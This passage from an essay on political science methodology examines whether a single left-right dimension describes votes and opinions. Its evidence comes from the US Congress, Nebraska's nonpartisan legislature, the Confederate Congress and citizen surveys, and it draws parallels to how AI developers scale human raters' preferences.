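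Cosponsorship is also an imperfect substitute for a vote. Talbert and Potoski recorded whether each member cosponsored a bill, but a member who did not sign a farm bill may have had no objection to it. The average bill had about 15 cosponsors in a chamber of 435. Some of the extra dimensions could therefore reflect which subjects members follow instead of what they want. Party leaders also put less pressure on members at this early stage, so comparing cosponsorship with floor votes cannot separate the effect of agenda control from that of party discipline. House members told the researchers that on minor issues they often rushed to the floor and followed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from their leaders.

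Changes in which subjects reach the floor are another kind of evidence. Ringenberg studied 10,241 House roll calls to test Aage Clausen's 1973 theory that legislators hold consistent positions within each policy area but align differently across areas. He compared the angles of the roll calls' cutting lines in a two-dimensional map of the House. A vertical line means only left-right position matters, and a flatter line means the second dimension matters too.

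The House held almost no roll calls on abortion between 1979 and 1990. It held many more from 1991 to 2002, and their lines were consistently flatter than those of other votes. Gun control had the largest effect of any subject in 1995–96, but there were no roll calls on it in the next two years. Ringenberg thinks members' positions on these subjects probably stayed the same while the agenda changed. If so, the apparent number of dimensions depended on which votes the House held. However, the study does not show that leaders kept abortion and guns off the floor for that reason, and some subjects did not fit the theory. Foreign policy had no clear effect in any single Congress after 1979, and votes on crime followed the left-right dimension more closely than average.

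An AI developer's choice of prompts can have the same effect. If nearly all the prompts concern national politics, the ratings will contain little information about raters' disagreements over medical advice or fiction.

### Several questions in one vote

Leaders who cannot keep a question off the floor may be able to attach it to another. Suppose a chamber has four blocs of 25 members, and a member's view on a health plan does not predict their view on a farm subsidy. The table shows how much each bloc would gain or lose from each proposal and from a package that enacts both.

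| Bloc | Health plan | Farm subsidy | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| B | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −3 |

If the chamber votes on the proposals separately, A and B support the health plan against C and D, while A and C support the farm subsidy against B and D. No ordering of the blocs along a line produces both divisions. The best one-dimensional model misclassifies one bloc on one vote, which makes 25 errors. Both votes are ties, so there are 100 minority votes in total and the APRE is 0.75. A second dimension raises it to 1.

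If the chamber votes only on the package, A and B vote yea and C and D vote nay. Every package of this kind divides the chamber the same way, so one dimension predicts every vote. The blocs still disagree about farm subsidies. B likes the package less than A does because of the subsidy, but both blocs' votes are recorded as yea.

The disagreement disappears from the record because health counts for more in every package. Suppose another bill combines the same health plan with a farm subsidy three times as large. B now loses 1 and C gains 1, so A and C vote yea, B and D vote nay, and the second dimension reappears. Bundling therefore hides a dimension only if the same issue dominates nearly every package. The same condition applies when raters compare complete AI responses.

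Congress often bundles questions, especially in spending bills. A 1998 omnibus appropriations bill contained 27 provisions that changed policy in ways other than spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House traditionally considered most regular appropriations bills separately and under open rules. Beginning in 2013, majorities of both parties increasingly restricted amendments and combined several appropriations bills into "minibuses". These practices give members fewer chances to divide differently on different subjects. But they cannot explain the whole rise of the single dimension, because a single dimension began to fit Senate votes better in the 1960s.

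### Scaling votes bill by bill

Researchers also combine questions when they scale all the votes of a Congress together. Members cast each vote separately, so pooling does not change how anyone voted, but it can make a real disagreement look unimportant.

Suppose a Congress holds 500 roll calls, each with 150 minority votes, and 20 of them concern a farm bill that divides members along a second dimension. A one-dimensional model makes 100 errors on each of these 20 votes, or 2,000 in all. If adding the second dimension removed all 2,000 errors, it would raise the APRE for the whole Congress by less than three percentage points, because there are 75,000 minority votes. For the farm bill alone, it would raise the APRE from 0.33 to 1. A researcher looking only at the pooled result might leave out a dimension that decided the farm bill.

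Roberts and colleagues tested how much the level of pooling matters by grouping the roll calls of both chambers from 1955 to 2008 by bill and by policy area. For each group, they measured how much each added dimension reduced the errors. They found complex voting patterns on most major bills. When they combined votes into larger groups, the number of dimensions fell and the liberal-conservative dimension became more dominant.

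They consider this a serious problem for theories of lawmaking, which usually try to explain what happens to a particular bill. The legislator whose position is the median across a whole Congress's votes may have no special influence over a bill that divides members differently.

Each annual appropriations bill funds a different part of the government, so votes on these bills can test whether representatives fall in the same order on different subjects. Crespin and Rohde (2010), in *Dimensions, issues, and bills*, studied all House roll calls on the 13 annual appropriations bills in eight Congresses. They found that voting across these subjects was multidimensional and that members did not follow a consistent ideological line in all of them. Ringenberg reports that military spending, foreign affairs and agriculture were the areas with distinct patterns.

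This appears to conflict with Poole and Rosenthal's test on the House of 1977–78, in which members' positions on different subjects were strongly correlated. But one of their four groups of votes combined several leftover subjects, which could hide a pattern specific to farm votes. And their lowest correlations involved foreign and defense policy, where Crespin and Rohde found distinct voting. The two results can both be true if a general left-right ordering influences votes on most subjects and some narrower subjects have additional divisions.

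AI developers face the same choice with the ratings they collect. A developer who scales ratings of thousands of prompts together may find that a second dimension hardly improves the fit, even though it explains most of the disagreement about one kind of request. This matters if the system has to make decisions about that kind of request specifically.

### Dimensions that come from chance

Small groups of votes can also appear to have more dimensions than they do. The four blocs in the earlier example produced an APRE of 0.75 with one dimension and 1 with two. If 100 members with no opinions flipped coins on two votes, about 25 would fall into each of the same four patterns, and the results would be nearly identical. With three coin-flip votes, a second dimension would still raise the expected APRE in a large chamber from about 0.67 to about 0.92. Further votes would distinguish the two cases,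 because only the blocs would divide the same way the next time health or farming came up.

This is a particular concern for the study by Roberts and colleagues, because a single bill may have only a few roll calls. They used optimal classification, which, according to Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works*, searches for the positions and dividing planes that correctly classify as many of the recorded choices as possible. It will therefore use an added dimension to fit chance variation as well as real patterns. Finding the pattern again over 27 Congresses doesn't rule this out, since small groups of votes would exaggerate the number of dimensions every time.

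A fairer test would compare the roll calls on each bill with random sets of the same number of roll calls from the same Congress. If the random sets appeared to have as many dimensions, the number of votes would explain the result. A model can also estimate legislators' positions separately for each policy area while pulling the estimates for areas with few votes toward the overall ordering, so that a few unusual votes do not create a new dimension.

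Chance explains less of what Crespin and Rohde found. Random errors could make the orderings of members on two subjects look less alike than they are, especially if one subject had few votes. But each appropriations bill returns every year, so this can be checked directly. If members' order on agriculture in one year predicts their votes on agriculture the next year better than their general left-right position does, the difference between the orderings is real.

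Talbert and Potoski tested whether information from outside the data they had scaled could predict members' positions on their dimensions in 1995–96. They used members' party, committee assignments and district characteristics, such as rural population and employment in mining. These variables explained 43 percent of the variation on the dimension for agriculture and the environment, but only 10 percent on the one for crime, foreign affairs and civil rights. Random noise would be very unlikely to follow district characteristics as closely as the agricultural dimension did, so that dimension is much better supported than the other.

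The most direct protection against overfitting is to test predictions on held-out data. De Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley did this for final-passage votes from 2009 to 2014 in *Policy and the Structure of Roll Call Voting in the U.S. House*. They found that a bill's topic and the committees involved were important for predicting votes, while other variables, including members' ideology, had little predictive power. They concluded that a single left-right line does not adequately describe congressional politics.

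However, this result does not establish how many dimensions there are. Some bills, such as those naming post offices, pass with almost no opposition. A model that recognizes such bills can predict a large number of yeas without information about which members disagree. Topics are evidence of a second dimension only if they help predict which members vote together, as well as how many vote yea.

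## Nebraska and the Confederate Congress

The voting record of the US Congress gives little idea of how legislators would vote without party organization. Two other American legislatures are closer to that case: Nebraska's, which has been officially nonpartisan since 1937, and the Confederate Congress, which had no organized parties during the Civil War. Members of both had party backgrounds and worked under rules much like those of partisan legislatures. If shared ideology is enough to produce a single dimension, that dimension should appear in their votes too.

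### Candidates and votes in Nebraska

Ballots for Nebraska's single-chamber legislature carry no party labels, and the members have no party caucuses or majority leader. The political scientist Seth Masket writes in Good Authority that they also elect their speaker by secret ballot, so no party can check who supported its choice. Members still have party loyalties. *The Impact of Party on Voting Behavior in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (Welch and Carlson, 1973) mentions interviews in which legislators readily identified themselves with one of the two major parties.

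Wright and Schaffner (2002), in *The Influence of Party*, compared Nebraska's legislature with the Kansas Senate, a largely similar body with ordinary parties. They expected differences to appear first in elections, because parties competing for votes combine many issues into two opposing packages. Candidates' opinions should therefore fit one dimension better in Kansas than in Nebraska.

To test this, Wright and Schaffner applied factor analysis to the candidates' positions on campaign issues. The method estimates a small number of underlying factors that could account for the correlations between answers to different questions. If candidates who want lower taxes also tend to oppose gun control and abortion, for example, a single factor can represent all three opinions.

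According to Wikisum's *Wright and Schaffner*, a summary by graduate students, a single partisan dimension dominated candidates' opinions in both Nebraska and Kansas. A single dimension fit the Kansas candidates somewhat better, but the two states were much more alike than Wright and Schaffner had expected. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was also about as wide in Nebraska as in Kansas.

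The two states' roll calls differed far more. Party explained the main division in the Kansas chamber but not in Nebraska's, where it seemed to form a strong second dimension. Wright and Schaffner concluded that the clear structure of partisan politics disappears when parties are not active in the legislature.

This result does not support their account of elections, as the Wikisum summary points out. If nonpartisan elections produce candidates much like those in Kansas, elections cannot explain why the two chambers vote differently. The cause is more likely inside the legislature, where Kansas has party leaders and party-run committees and Nebraska does not.

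Wright and Schaffner's comparison also weakens the reply that ideology organizes opinion with or without institutions. Ideology did organize the opinions of Nebraska's candidates, but that was not enough to organize the legislature's votes. A designer who surveyed those candidates would have found one main dimension and could have wrongly expected it to predict their votes. A designer who surveys raters' political opinions could make the same mistake about their ratings.

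Opinions and votes may differ partly because they cover different questions. Campaigns concentrate on prominent controversies, while legislatures also handle a lot of routine business. But this is also true in Kansas, where party still explained the main division.

A more serious objection is that the two chambers may hold recorded votes for different purposes. In many states, legislators request a recorded vote to embarrass the other party or to make members of their own party show loyalty. Nebraska's legislators have little reason to do either, and Wright and Schaffner observe that partisanship does not help incumbents there win reelection.

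Suppose members of both legislatures disagree by party on 40 bills and by region on another 40. If Kansas records votes mainly on the first group and Nebraska mainly on the second, scaling will produce a different main dimension in each state, even if the members have identical opinions. Wright and Schaffner tried to address this concern by comparing the two chambers' roll calls. According to the Wikisum summary, the comparison instead revealed strikingly different habits. The nonpartisan organization of Nebraska's legislature may therefore have changed which votes were recorded as well as how members voted.

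### Unstructured voting and added dimensions

Welch and Carlson had found little structure in Nebraska's votes three decades earlier. They wanted to know why party usually predicts how legislators vote. Leaders might organize the voting, or members of a party might share beliefs or represent similar districts. Nebraska's members had party loyalties and districts but no party leaders, so they could test the last two explanations without the first.

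Welch and Carlson studied one session from 1927, before Nebraska's legislature became nonpartisan, and four later ones. They grouped roll calls into Guttman scales, which are sets of votes that a single ordering of the legislators can reproduce with few errors. The ordering A, B, C, D did this for the four voters in the first example of a one-dimensional table.

In the nonpartisan sessions, the votes formed many small scales instead of one large one. The scale most closely related to party came from 1959, and five of its six votes concerned a recount of the 1958 election for governor. Nebraska elects its governor on a partisan ballot, so members had an obvious reason to take their party's side. Even so, party accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in members' positions on that scale.

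Votes can form many small scales without having many dimensions. Welch and Carlson cite an earlier analysis of the US House by Charles Farris, who found 27 scales. All but three had a correlation of at least 0.3 with party, so the scales were largely versions of the same division. In Nebraska, neither party nor the characteristics of members' districts explained most of the scales.

Chance can also create scales. If a researcher accepts up to 10 percent error, a vote with only 10 percent of members in the minority will fit any scale, whoever those members are. Welch and Carlson discarded four scales that seemed to result from chance, but they could not be sure that the rest were real.

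They concluded that neither party loyalty nor the interests of similar districts organizes voting without party leaders. Legislatures in California and Tennessee, where parties were weak at the time, also had relatively unstructured votes. However, Nebraska's parties were already weak in 1927, when party had little relation even to votes on primary elections, which usually divide the parties. The later lack of structure may therefore be partly due to Nebraska's earlier politics as well as the nonpartisan rules.

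"Unstructured" voting could mean low constraint, additional dimensions, or both. Wright and Schaffner's results point to an additional dimension, since party was secondary to some other division. Data from more states suggest that constraint was also low.

Shor and McCarty (2010), in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures*, collected roll calls from the mid-1990s onward for all the state legislatures. Scores estimated separately for two chambers have no common unit, so a 1 in Kansas may not mean the same as a 1 in Nebraska. They solved this problem with a recurring survey of legislative candidates in different states. The answers show how far apart legislators from different chambers are, much as a few cities that appear on two maps let a reader convert one map's scale into the other's.

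Enik Rising's *Nebraska* (2010), a political science blog post, quotes a passage of the paper that reports an APRE of 27 percent for one dimension in Nebraska. That is about half the one-dimension figure in Poole and Rosenthal's data on the US House.

But Arkansas, Louisiana, West Virginia and Wyoming, all partisan states, scored even lower than Nebraska. Results were similar when Shor and McCarty allowed a second dimension, so a single missing dimension is unlikely to explain Nebraska's weak fit. Much of the voting was probably hard to predict from any position that members held consistently.

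The four states show that formal parties do not guarantee a good one-dimensional fit. One party controlled both chambers in each of those states during the period these data cover. A reader commenting on the Enik Rising post argues that the result is compatible with Wright and Schaffner's account, because they had compared Nebraska with the one-party governments of the old South. When one party has a secure majority, its members can disagree among themselves without much risk of losing control. If this explanation is right, competition between parties may matter more than party labels and offices.

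### The Confederate House

The Confederate Congress had no parties partly because its founders had removed the issues that had divided the old parties. Before the war, Southern Democrats and Whigs had disagreed mainly about tariffs to protect industry and federal money for "internal improvements" such as canals and harbors. Broadstreet's *HPE and the Confederate Constitution*, an essay by the political scientist Jeffery Jenkins, describes how Democrats used their majority at the 1861 constitutional convention to prohibit both, with a narrow exception for navigation.

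Party still predicted votes at the convention. On a motion to set aside the ban on internal improvements, Jenkins knew the former party of 39 of the delegates who voted, and party correctly predicted 31 of their votes. Guessing the majority side for every delegate would have correctly predicted 23, so using party cut the errors from 16 to 8.

Once the constitution had settled these questions, the old parties had little left to fight about, and no new ones formed before the Confederacy collapsed. Control of the committees also shows how little the old affiliations mattered. Jenkins and Napolio (2024), in *Arming the Enslaved?*, report that after the elections of 1862, former Democrats were a minority on 17 of the 22 committees, although they were still the largest group in the chamber. An organized party of that size would not normally give up so many committees.

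In 1999 Jenkins compared roll calls in the Confederate House and the US House from the same period. The two chambers had very similar rules and voted mostly on the same five subjects: conscription, habeas corpus, slavery, the seizure of private goods for military use, and paying for the war. Jenkins and Napolio (2023), in *Political Parties, Congressional Politics, and the American Civil War*, summarize the finding that votes in the US House fit a spatial model significantly better. They describe voting in the Confederacy as largely chaotic and attribute the difference to parties.

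Jenkins (2000), in *Examining the robustness of ideological voting*, then followed members who had served in the US House before moving to the Confederate one. If positions reflect lasting convictions, these members should usually have kept the same left-right order in both chambers. Jenkins found little such stability. Keith Poole had concluded from the US record that members of Congress "die in their ideological boots", keeping the same position throughout their careers. Jenkins argued that they do so because a strong party system organizes their votes. Members of Congress who switch parties also change position, but the Confederate members had lost their party system altogether.

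Jenkins and Napolio call the comparison a natural experiment in which the existence of parties was the only significant difference. This overstates the case, because the two chambers voted on similar subjects but disagreed about different things. Slavery divided Republicans from many Democrats in the US House, whereas the founders of the Confederacy agreed on preserving it. Even without party leaders, the US House might have had a more one-dimensional voting record than the Confederate House, because its members disagreed more deeply.

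Southerners in the US House often voted together on slavery, so scaling would place many of them close together, and a small error in estimating their positions could change their order. This complicates the test of members who moved to the Confederate Congress, because some of their apparent instability may come from measurement error, though such error is unlikely to explain why former party affiliation mattered so much less there.

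Unlike the US Constitution, the Confederate Constitution required every law to relate to a single subject. Members could still trade votes on separate bills, but they had less opportunity to combine unrelated questions in one vote. This limit on bundling could also have contributed to the poorer fit that Jenkins attributes to the absence of parties.

Other evidence from the Confederacy favors the opposing view. Jenkins compared successive sessions of the Confederate House and found that members' positions were moderately stable and became more so over time, even after Union invasion disrupted members' connection to their constituents. He concluded that ideologies will develop without parties as long as ideological labels help politicians win elections. Historian Richard Beringer likewise found that "peace" and "war" factions in the Confederate Congress became more stable as the war went on.

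These new positions did not follow the old party lines. In a scaling of House votes from 1864 and 1865, a few former Whigs were at the left end, but most former Whigs and Democrats were scattered across the map. Jenkins saw little ideological structure in the map. Members can vote consistently from session to session even when one dimension does not fit the chamber's votes well.

This explanation for the growing stability does not easily apply to raters. They may be consistent because they have firm opinions, but they lack the electoral incentive that Jenkins thought would produce ideology even without parties.

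### How Nebraska became polarized

Nebraska's legislature changed from what Wright and Schaffner had described. Shor and McCarty found that it polarized faster than 75 other state chambers between 1996 and 2008. On average, it was more polarized than only 17 others, so it started from a low level.

For this comparison, they measured the average distance between members, which does not require party labels. This average can rise without members separating into two camps. For example, four legislators at −3, −1, 1 and 3 are on average 3.3 apart, and so are four legislators with two at −2.5 and two at 2.5. Only the second group forms two clusters, as the polarized parties did in the Senate simulations.

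Masket reports in Good Authority that Nebraska's legislature became more partisan than Kansas's in 2010 and continued to polarize afterward. Over the preceding decade, it had polarized faster than any other state legislature. Nebraska kept its nonpartisan ballots and its rules for organizing the chamber throughout this period.

*Polarization without Parties* (Masket and Shor 2014) uses interviews and campaign finance records to explain how this happened. Nebraska adopted term limits in 2000, and they began forcing members out in 2006. Many seats that the same people had held for decades opened up, and candidates were hard to find, so the state parties began recruiting them. Republican leaders increasingly looked for firm conservatives and Democratic leaders for reliable liberals.

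Donors changed as well. The same person or group had commonly given $500 to a Republican candidate and then $500 to a Democrat in another district. Masket and Shor analyzed donations as a network and found that major donors were becoming less likely to give across party lines. A legislator who worked with the other party could once expect the same donors to support both sides, but the newer donors expected more loyalty.

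The pressure came mainly from outside the legislature. Many members told interviewers they were content with weak partisanship. Party chairmen, consultants, donors and Governor Dave Heineman, a former Republican chairman, wanted particular policies and saw partisanship as a way to get them. They formed an informal party network that could recruit, fund and oppose legislators without holding office in the chamber.

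The timing fits this account only in part. Term limits had not yet removed anyone in most of the years from 1996 to 2008, so if the rise was already under way then, it had another cause at first. National politics may have been that cause, since most state legislatures were polarizing in the same period. Money also continued to matter after the years that Masket and Shor studied. Observers interviewed by the Flatwater Free Press said that spending by the wealthy governor Pete Ricketts made the legislature more partisan, but the outlet considers its effect impossible to separate from those of term limits and national politics.

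Masket and Shor explain the growing distance between the parties, not the number of dimensions. If the Senate simulations are a good guide, the wider gap should also have made a single dimension fit Nebraska's votes better, but this is an inference from one measure to another. With that qualification, the two periods in Nebraska suggest that removing formal parties can weaken the single dimension, as it seems to have done in the roll calls that Wright and Schaffner studied. They also suggest that informal networks can still restore that dimension, particularly where the members' own opinions are already divided by party.

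Informal networks had a similar effect in Illinois, where delegates to an officially nonpartisan constitutional convention still voted largely by party. Welch and Carlson, citing a 1972 study of the convention, point out that many delegates answered to Cook County's Democratic organization or had strong ties to party organizations elsewhere in the state.

Raters may therefore be subject to party influence even without a party whip. Political organizations have little reason to get involved when a company hires raters to judge ordinary requests. But if an AI developer invites the public to vote on how its system should treat abortion or immigration, activists have a reason to recruit participants who agree with them. The results could then fall along a single dimension because of who was recruited, even if nobody told participants how to vote.

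## Citizens asked the questions legislators vote on

Parties have even less control over ordinary citizens than they had over Nebraska's candidates. Nobody recruits citizens for their opinions, and no leader sees how they answer a survey. If discipline and agenda control fully explained why votes in Congress fit a single dimension, citizens' opinions should require more than one. Marble and Tyler found that one dimension was enough for citizens, as it was for senators. This is the strongest evidence against a purely institutional account.

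### Predicting hidden answers

Marble and Tyler hid about a tenth of each group's answers, fitted models with zero to five dimensions to the rest, and tested how well each model predicted the hidden answers. The model with no dimensions always predicts the more common answer to a question, regardless of who is answering.

The tables differed greatly in size. Marble and Tyler (2020), in *Online Appendix for “The Structure of Political Choices”*, list 645 roll calls from the Senate of 2005–06 and a questionnaire that nearly 12,800 politicians answered at least in part. They also list 27 questions from the 2012 American National Election Study, an academic survey, with answers from about 2,050 people. The survey covered subjects such as health insurance, abortion, defense spending and immigration. Some questions offered as many as seven answers, which the researchers reduced to two by splitting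 them at the average.

The first dimension improved the predictions for both politicians and the public, and further dimensions added little or nothing. The first dimension corrected about two thirds of the errors for politicians but only about a fifth for the public. If the model without dimensions predicted 60 of 100 hidden answers correctly in both groups, adding one dimension would raise the total to about 87 for politicians and 68 for the public.

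Marble and Tyler tested whether their procedure could count dimensions by running it on artificial data with zero to five true dimensions. Some of the datasets were the size of the Senate's record, and others had 1,000 people and 20 questions, like a survey. In every case the predictions were most accurate when the model had the true number of dimensions. However, each dimension in the artificial data affected every question equally strongly, so the simulations do not show that the procedure would detect a dimension that matters for only two or three questions.

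Two further checks supported the low number of dimensions. Marble and Tyler repeated the analysis using the probabilities the model gave to people's actual answers, and reached the same conclusions. These probabilities can improve even when the number of correct predictions doesn't, for example when the actual answer gets a probability of 95 percent instead of 51. Marble and Tyler also compared all of the roughly two million pairs of people in the 2012 survey. People who gave mostly the same answers were close together on the estimated map, and this relationship looked much the same with one dimension as with five.

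### The same questions for politicians and citizens

Politicians might be more predictable than citizens only because they face different questions. Senators vote on bills that leaders choose, many of which divide the parties, while a survey can include subjects on which the parties have no clear positions. Marble and Tyler therefore used another 2012 survey, in which about 54,000 people said how they would vote on ten measures. These included Representative Paul Ryan's budget, the Keystone oil pipeline, a trade agreement with South Korea and the end of the ban on openly gay soldiers. The researchers matched nine of the ten to Senate roll calls.

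On these questions, the model without dimensions predicted 63 percent of the public's hidden answers. Marble and Tyler raised this to 71 percent by adding one dimension, compared with nearly 90 percent for senators. The added dimension cut the public's errors by about a fifth, from 37 to 29 per hundred, so citizens were not much more predictable on the senators' questions than in the general survey.

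Senators are also older, richer and better educated than most citizens. To make the comparison fairer, Marble and Tyler assembled 500 respondents who resembled senators. All identified with a major party and had college degrees and family incomes of at least $150,000, and about 80 percent were men. Marble and Tyler concluded that differences in the agenda do not explain why politicians are more predictable than citizens.

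Another possibility is that politicians are consistent because party leaders, donors and voters are watching. An anonymous survey removes most of this pressure. Marble and Tyler used one such survey, of 225 state legislators, from Broockman (2015), *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, which compared legislators' views with those of citizens. The survey's 31 questions ranged from school vouchers and the death penalty to public funding for the arts. The legislators were still far more predictable than the citizens in the academic survey, who had answered different questions.

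This comparison also removes a possible flaw in the Senate results. A person is easier to predict from 645 roll calls than from a few survey answers, because the roll calls locate the person much more precisely. The state legislators didn't have this advantage, because they answered only a few more questions than the citizens did.

The gap remains when citizens and legislators answer the same questions. Broockman surveyed both groups, and *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, compares their answers to the policy questions he asked both. It estimates that one dimension accounts for 55 percent of the variation in the legislators' answers and 15 percent of the variation in the citizens'.

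### Selection before the survey

The anonymous survey is evidence against part of the argument about AI. Legislators are free of party discipline at least while they answer in private, and one dimension still describes their opinions well. Opinions can therefore line up without discipline. Discipline may still matter for votes, since the opinions of Nebraska's candidates mostly fit one dimension, but party was not the main division in the legislature where they voted.

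The matched roll calls are weaker evidence about agenda control, because Congress had already selected the questions and the survey's designers then chose ten prominent ones. Two were the Affordable Care Act and its repeal, so a person's answer to one nearly determines the other, and several more concerned taxes or the budget. A list like this favors a single dimension. The test shows that citizens are less consistent than senators even on Congress's agenda, but not how either group would divide on questions that leaders kept off the floor.

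The 27 questions in the academic survey are better evidence on this point because no party leader chose them. But researchers also tend to choose subjects that the parties are fighting over. Broockman's main policy questions are an extreme case. Lauderdale and colleagues explain that the middle answer to each was existing policy, and the answers on either side were the typical positions of the two parties. A researcher can write such a question only about a subject on which both parties have taken positions.

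A better test would be to draw bills at random from the thousands that members introduce and ask both politicians and citizens about them. Politicians might then divide along more dimensions, as House members did when they cosponsored bills in the 1990s. But citizens might not divide this way if they have no settled views on the questions that agenda control keeps from a vote. Lauderdale and colleagues expect people's answers on less prominent subjects to be more unstable, with less of the variation coming from ideology or any other lasting opinion.

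Parties also select politicians before anyone surveys them, much as recruiters and donors came to do in Nebraska. A person who wants both strict gun control and a ban on abortion can appear in a survey of citizens but may have trouble winning either party's nomination. Parties could therefore make politicians' opinions consistent without persuading anyone to change a vote.

Legislators and citizens also differ in political knowledge. When Lauderdale and colleagues split citizens at the median score on a knowledge test, one dimension accounted for 23 percent of the variation in the more knowledgeable half and 12 percent in the less knowledgeable half. Legislators presumably know more than most of the upper half, so knowledge could explain some of the gap between that 23 percent and the legislators' 55 percent, but the sources do not show how much.

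Citizens are not selected in this way, yet one dimension was enough to describe their answers too. Institutions could explain this only indirectly, if citizens learned from the parties which opinions go together. A survey from a single year cannot show whether they did.

### Stable opinions that one dimension misses

The low constraint among citizens is an old finding. *A Political Spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026) traces the debate to Philip Converse, who in 1964 defined ideology broadly as any set of attitudes that depend on one another. The liberal-conservative line was almost the only such structure he found in his interviews, and most people's opinions did not follow it. He suspected that many answers were no better than coin flips.

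An answer that a person's other opinions fail to predict could be a coin flip, or it could be a firm opinion that happens not to fit. Researchers can tell these apart only by asking the same person twice. Broockman surveyed 1,137 citizens in January 2014 and questioned 513 of them again in late February. Lauderdale and colleagues used both rounds to divide each answer into three parts. With γᵢ again standing for a person's ideal point, their model is

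inclination of person i on question j in round t = βⱼγᵢ + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

The term βⱼγᵢ is the ideological part, which the person's answers to other questions help predict. The term νᵢⱼ is the idiosyncratic part, a departure from that prediction that persists in both rounds. The term εᵢⱼₜ is instability, which includes everything that changes between rounds. Suppose a woman's other answers suggest she wants slightly less immigration. If she asks for much more in both January and February, the departure is idiosyncratic. If she asks for much more in January and much less in February, most of the departure is instability.

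Across 13 policy questions, ideology accounted for an average of 14 percent of the variation, idiosyncratic opinions for 42 percent and instability for 45 percent (figures are rounded). Opinions on Medicare and taxes were among the most ideological. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable, but a person's ideology barely helped predict them. Opinions on labor unions were unstable and hard to predict.

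About half of what one dimension misses consists of opinions that people still held several weeks later, so coin flips are a poor description of it. Some of the rest may also be real opinion, since someone with a settled view can choose 5 on a seven-point scale one month and 6 the next. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the answers into three categories, the ideological share rose to 20 percent and the unstable share fell by the same amount. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue more generally that scholars have overstated how unstable and incoherent public opinion is.

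The decomposition also casts doubt on the finding that one dimension is enough to describe citizens' opinions. When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second dimension, the ideological share of the variation rose from 14 to 24 percent, while the share due to instability stayed the same. Some of the variation that had looked idiosyncratic apparently reflected a second dimension of disagreement common to many people.

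Marble and Tyler applied a stricter test, requiring an extra dimension to improve predictions of answers the model had not seen. An added dimension can account for more variation in the answers used to fit it and still fail this test. But their simulations do not show that the test would detect a second dimension this weak. In their artificial data with two dimensions, each dimension accounted for a third of the variation in people's inclinations on every question, whereas the second dimension here added ten percentage points. The safest reading is that citizens' answers have one main dimension and possibly a weaker second one.

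The number of questions on each subject also matters. If a survey has only one question about marijuana, a person's firm opinion on it is idiosyncratic almost by definition, because no other answer in the survey would predict it. If the researcher added questions about medical use, retail sales and growing plants at home, the answers would probably correlate, and scaling could find a marijuana dimension. The 42 percent of variation that is idiosyncratic could therefore yield more dimensions in a study that asks several questions on each subject.

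AI developers collect data of this kind. Every response has a length and a tone, so a rater's dislike of long answers can show up in many ratings. A developer who has the same person rate the same response twice can also find out how much of the unexplained variation is a lasting preference.

### Mixed opinions and moderate scores

When opinions are idiosyncratic, a person's position on a single dimension can mislead, because it measures how consistently they take one side, not how far they want policy to move. Broockman imagines a voter who would bar gay people from teaching in public schools but allow unlimited immigration. Asked whether gay marriage should be illegal and whether immigration should be restricted, this voter gives one conservative answer and one liberal answer, and scores as a moderate. A legislator who favors civil unions and modest limits on immigration gives two conservative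 answers and scores as an extremist.

A second example from Broockman shows what can go wrong when someone uses such scores to pool opinions. Five voters each take the liberal side on three of five issues, but on different combinations of issues, so that each issue has a liberal majority of three to two. Each voter scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A legislator who follows the majority on every issue scores 1 and appears more liberal than all five constituents. To match their median score, the legislator would have to oppose the majority on two issues.

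A system could make the same mistake by choosing an AI response because it appeals to people in the middle of an estimated dimension. Those people may have little in common except that their opinions are mixed.

Sabin-Miller and colleagues found evidence that many self-described moderates hold mixed views. They asked 508 Americans to place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale, in general and on 13 issues. People near the middle of the general scale varied more from issue to issue than people toward the ends. Having no room to move past the ends of the scale could produce some of this pattern, but none of the researchers' simulations of that effect produced a pattern as strong as the real one.

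In the same survey, people's general placement accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in their average position on ten policy statements, which looks like much more constraint than Lauderdale and colleagues found. The difference comes mainly from averaging. If one dimension accounts for 14 percent of the variation in each answer, and the rest is unrelated from one answer to the next, that dimension accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in an average of ten answers, because the unrelated parts largely cancel out. The near match with 61 percent is partly luck, since the questions and measures differed. But the calculation shows that a single dimension can describe a person's general leaning well and still predict individual opinions badly, and a system that has to decide about individual responses depends on predicting individual opinions.

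### The case for a low-dimensional public

Many scholars think the public's opinions have more structure than Converse believed. In *The Space of American Public Opinion*, Hare, Highton and Jones (2021) defend the hypothesis that a few dimensions organize these opinions. They accept Broockman's objection to ordinary scales and use a method that avoids it. They measure how much each pair of people disagrees across all the questions, then search for a map on which people who disagree more are further apart.

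On two seven-point questions, for example, a moderate might answer 4 and 4, and a person with mixed extreme views might answer 1 and 7. Both average 4, but their answers differ by three points on each question, so they appear at different points on the map. Two moderates who give the same answers appear at the same point. If most people combined their opinions in their own way, a map with few dimensions would fit their answers badly.

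Hare and colleagues found that a map with few dimensions worked well, particularly for people who knew more about politics. Economic and social opinions formed separate dimensions, but these were so closely related that a single dimension approximated both well. In models of how people voted for president, further dimensions often added nothing.

They explain this with a theory of two spaces, one in which every issue has its own dimension and a much simpler one in which a few broad principles connect the issues. Voters cannot follow every policy, and parties need a short way to tell voters what they would do. Both benefit if everyone uses the same few dimensions, even when issues such as taxes and abortion have no logical connection.

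The debate over AI separates ideology from institutions more sharply than this theory does. In Hare and colleagues' account, people naturally tend to simplify, but politicians and intellectuals help decide which opinions go together, and constraint is stronger when the parties are polarized. People would probably simplify their disagreements about AI responses too, but it is less certain that they would all do so in the same way, because no party tells them that a preference for short answers goes with a preference for cautious ones.

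The presidential vote is also an easy test for a single dimension, because voters with mixed opinions still have to choose between two candidates who each have positions on every issue. A dimension that predicts this choice well may predict opinions on separate issues much less well.

*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026) analyzes British survey data that follow the same people over time. It finds that ideology explains an important part of what people think and how they vote, and that some people lack meaningful opinions. But many hold definite views on a few issues, in combinations that no ideology predicts, and these views also affect how they vote. The book therefore calls electoral politics "highly multidimensional."

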